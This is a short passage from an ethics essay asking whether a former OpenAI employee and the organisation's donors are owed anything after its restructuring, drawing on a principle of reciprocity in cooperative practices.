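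Even without a promise, she could argue that she is owed something for her contribution. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) defends the principle that people who contribute to a cooperative practice have a claim to its benefits, as defined by its rules. She helped build something very valuable, but OpenAI's rules entitled her to a salary and let the board decide its structure. The principle therefore supports little claim beyond her salary unless the rules were unfair. She has some reason to call them unfair, since colleagues who stayed a few months longer could receive shares for continuing the same work.

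OpenAI could reasonably have offered shares or a payment to people who had accepted lower pay and left before the company existed. It could not repay donors, because a charity may not hand its assets to private people, but it could give a sum equal to their gifts to another charity that publishes its research. Matching all $133.2 million of gifts from 2016 to 2020 would cost less than 0.1 per cent of the value of the Foundation's stake.
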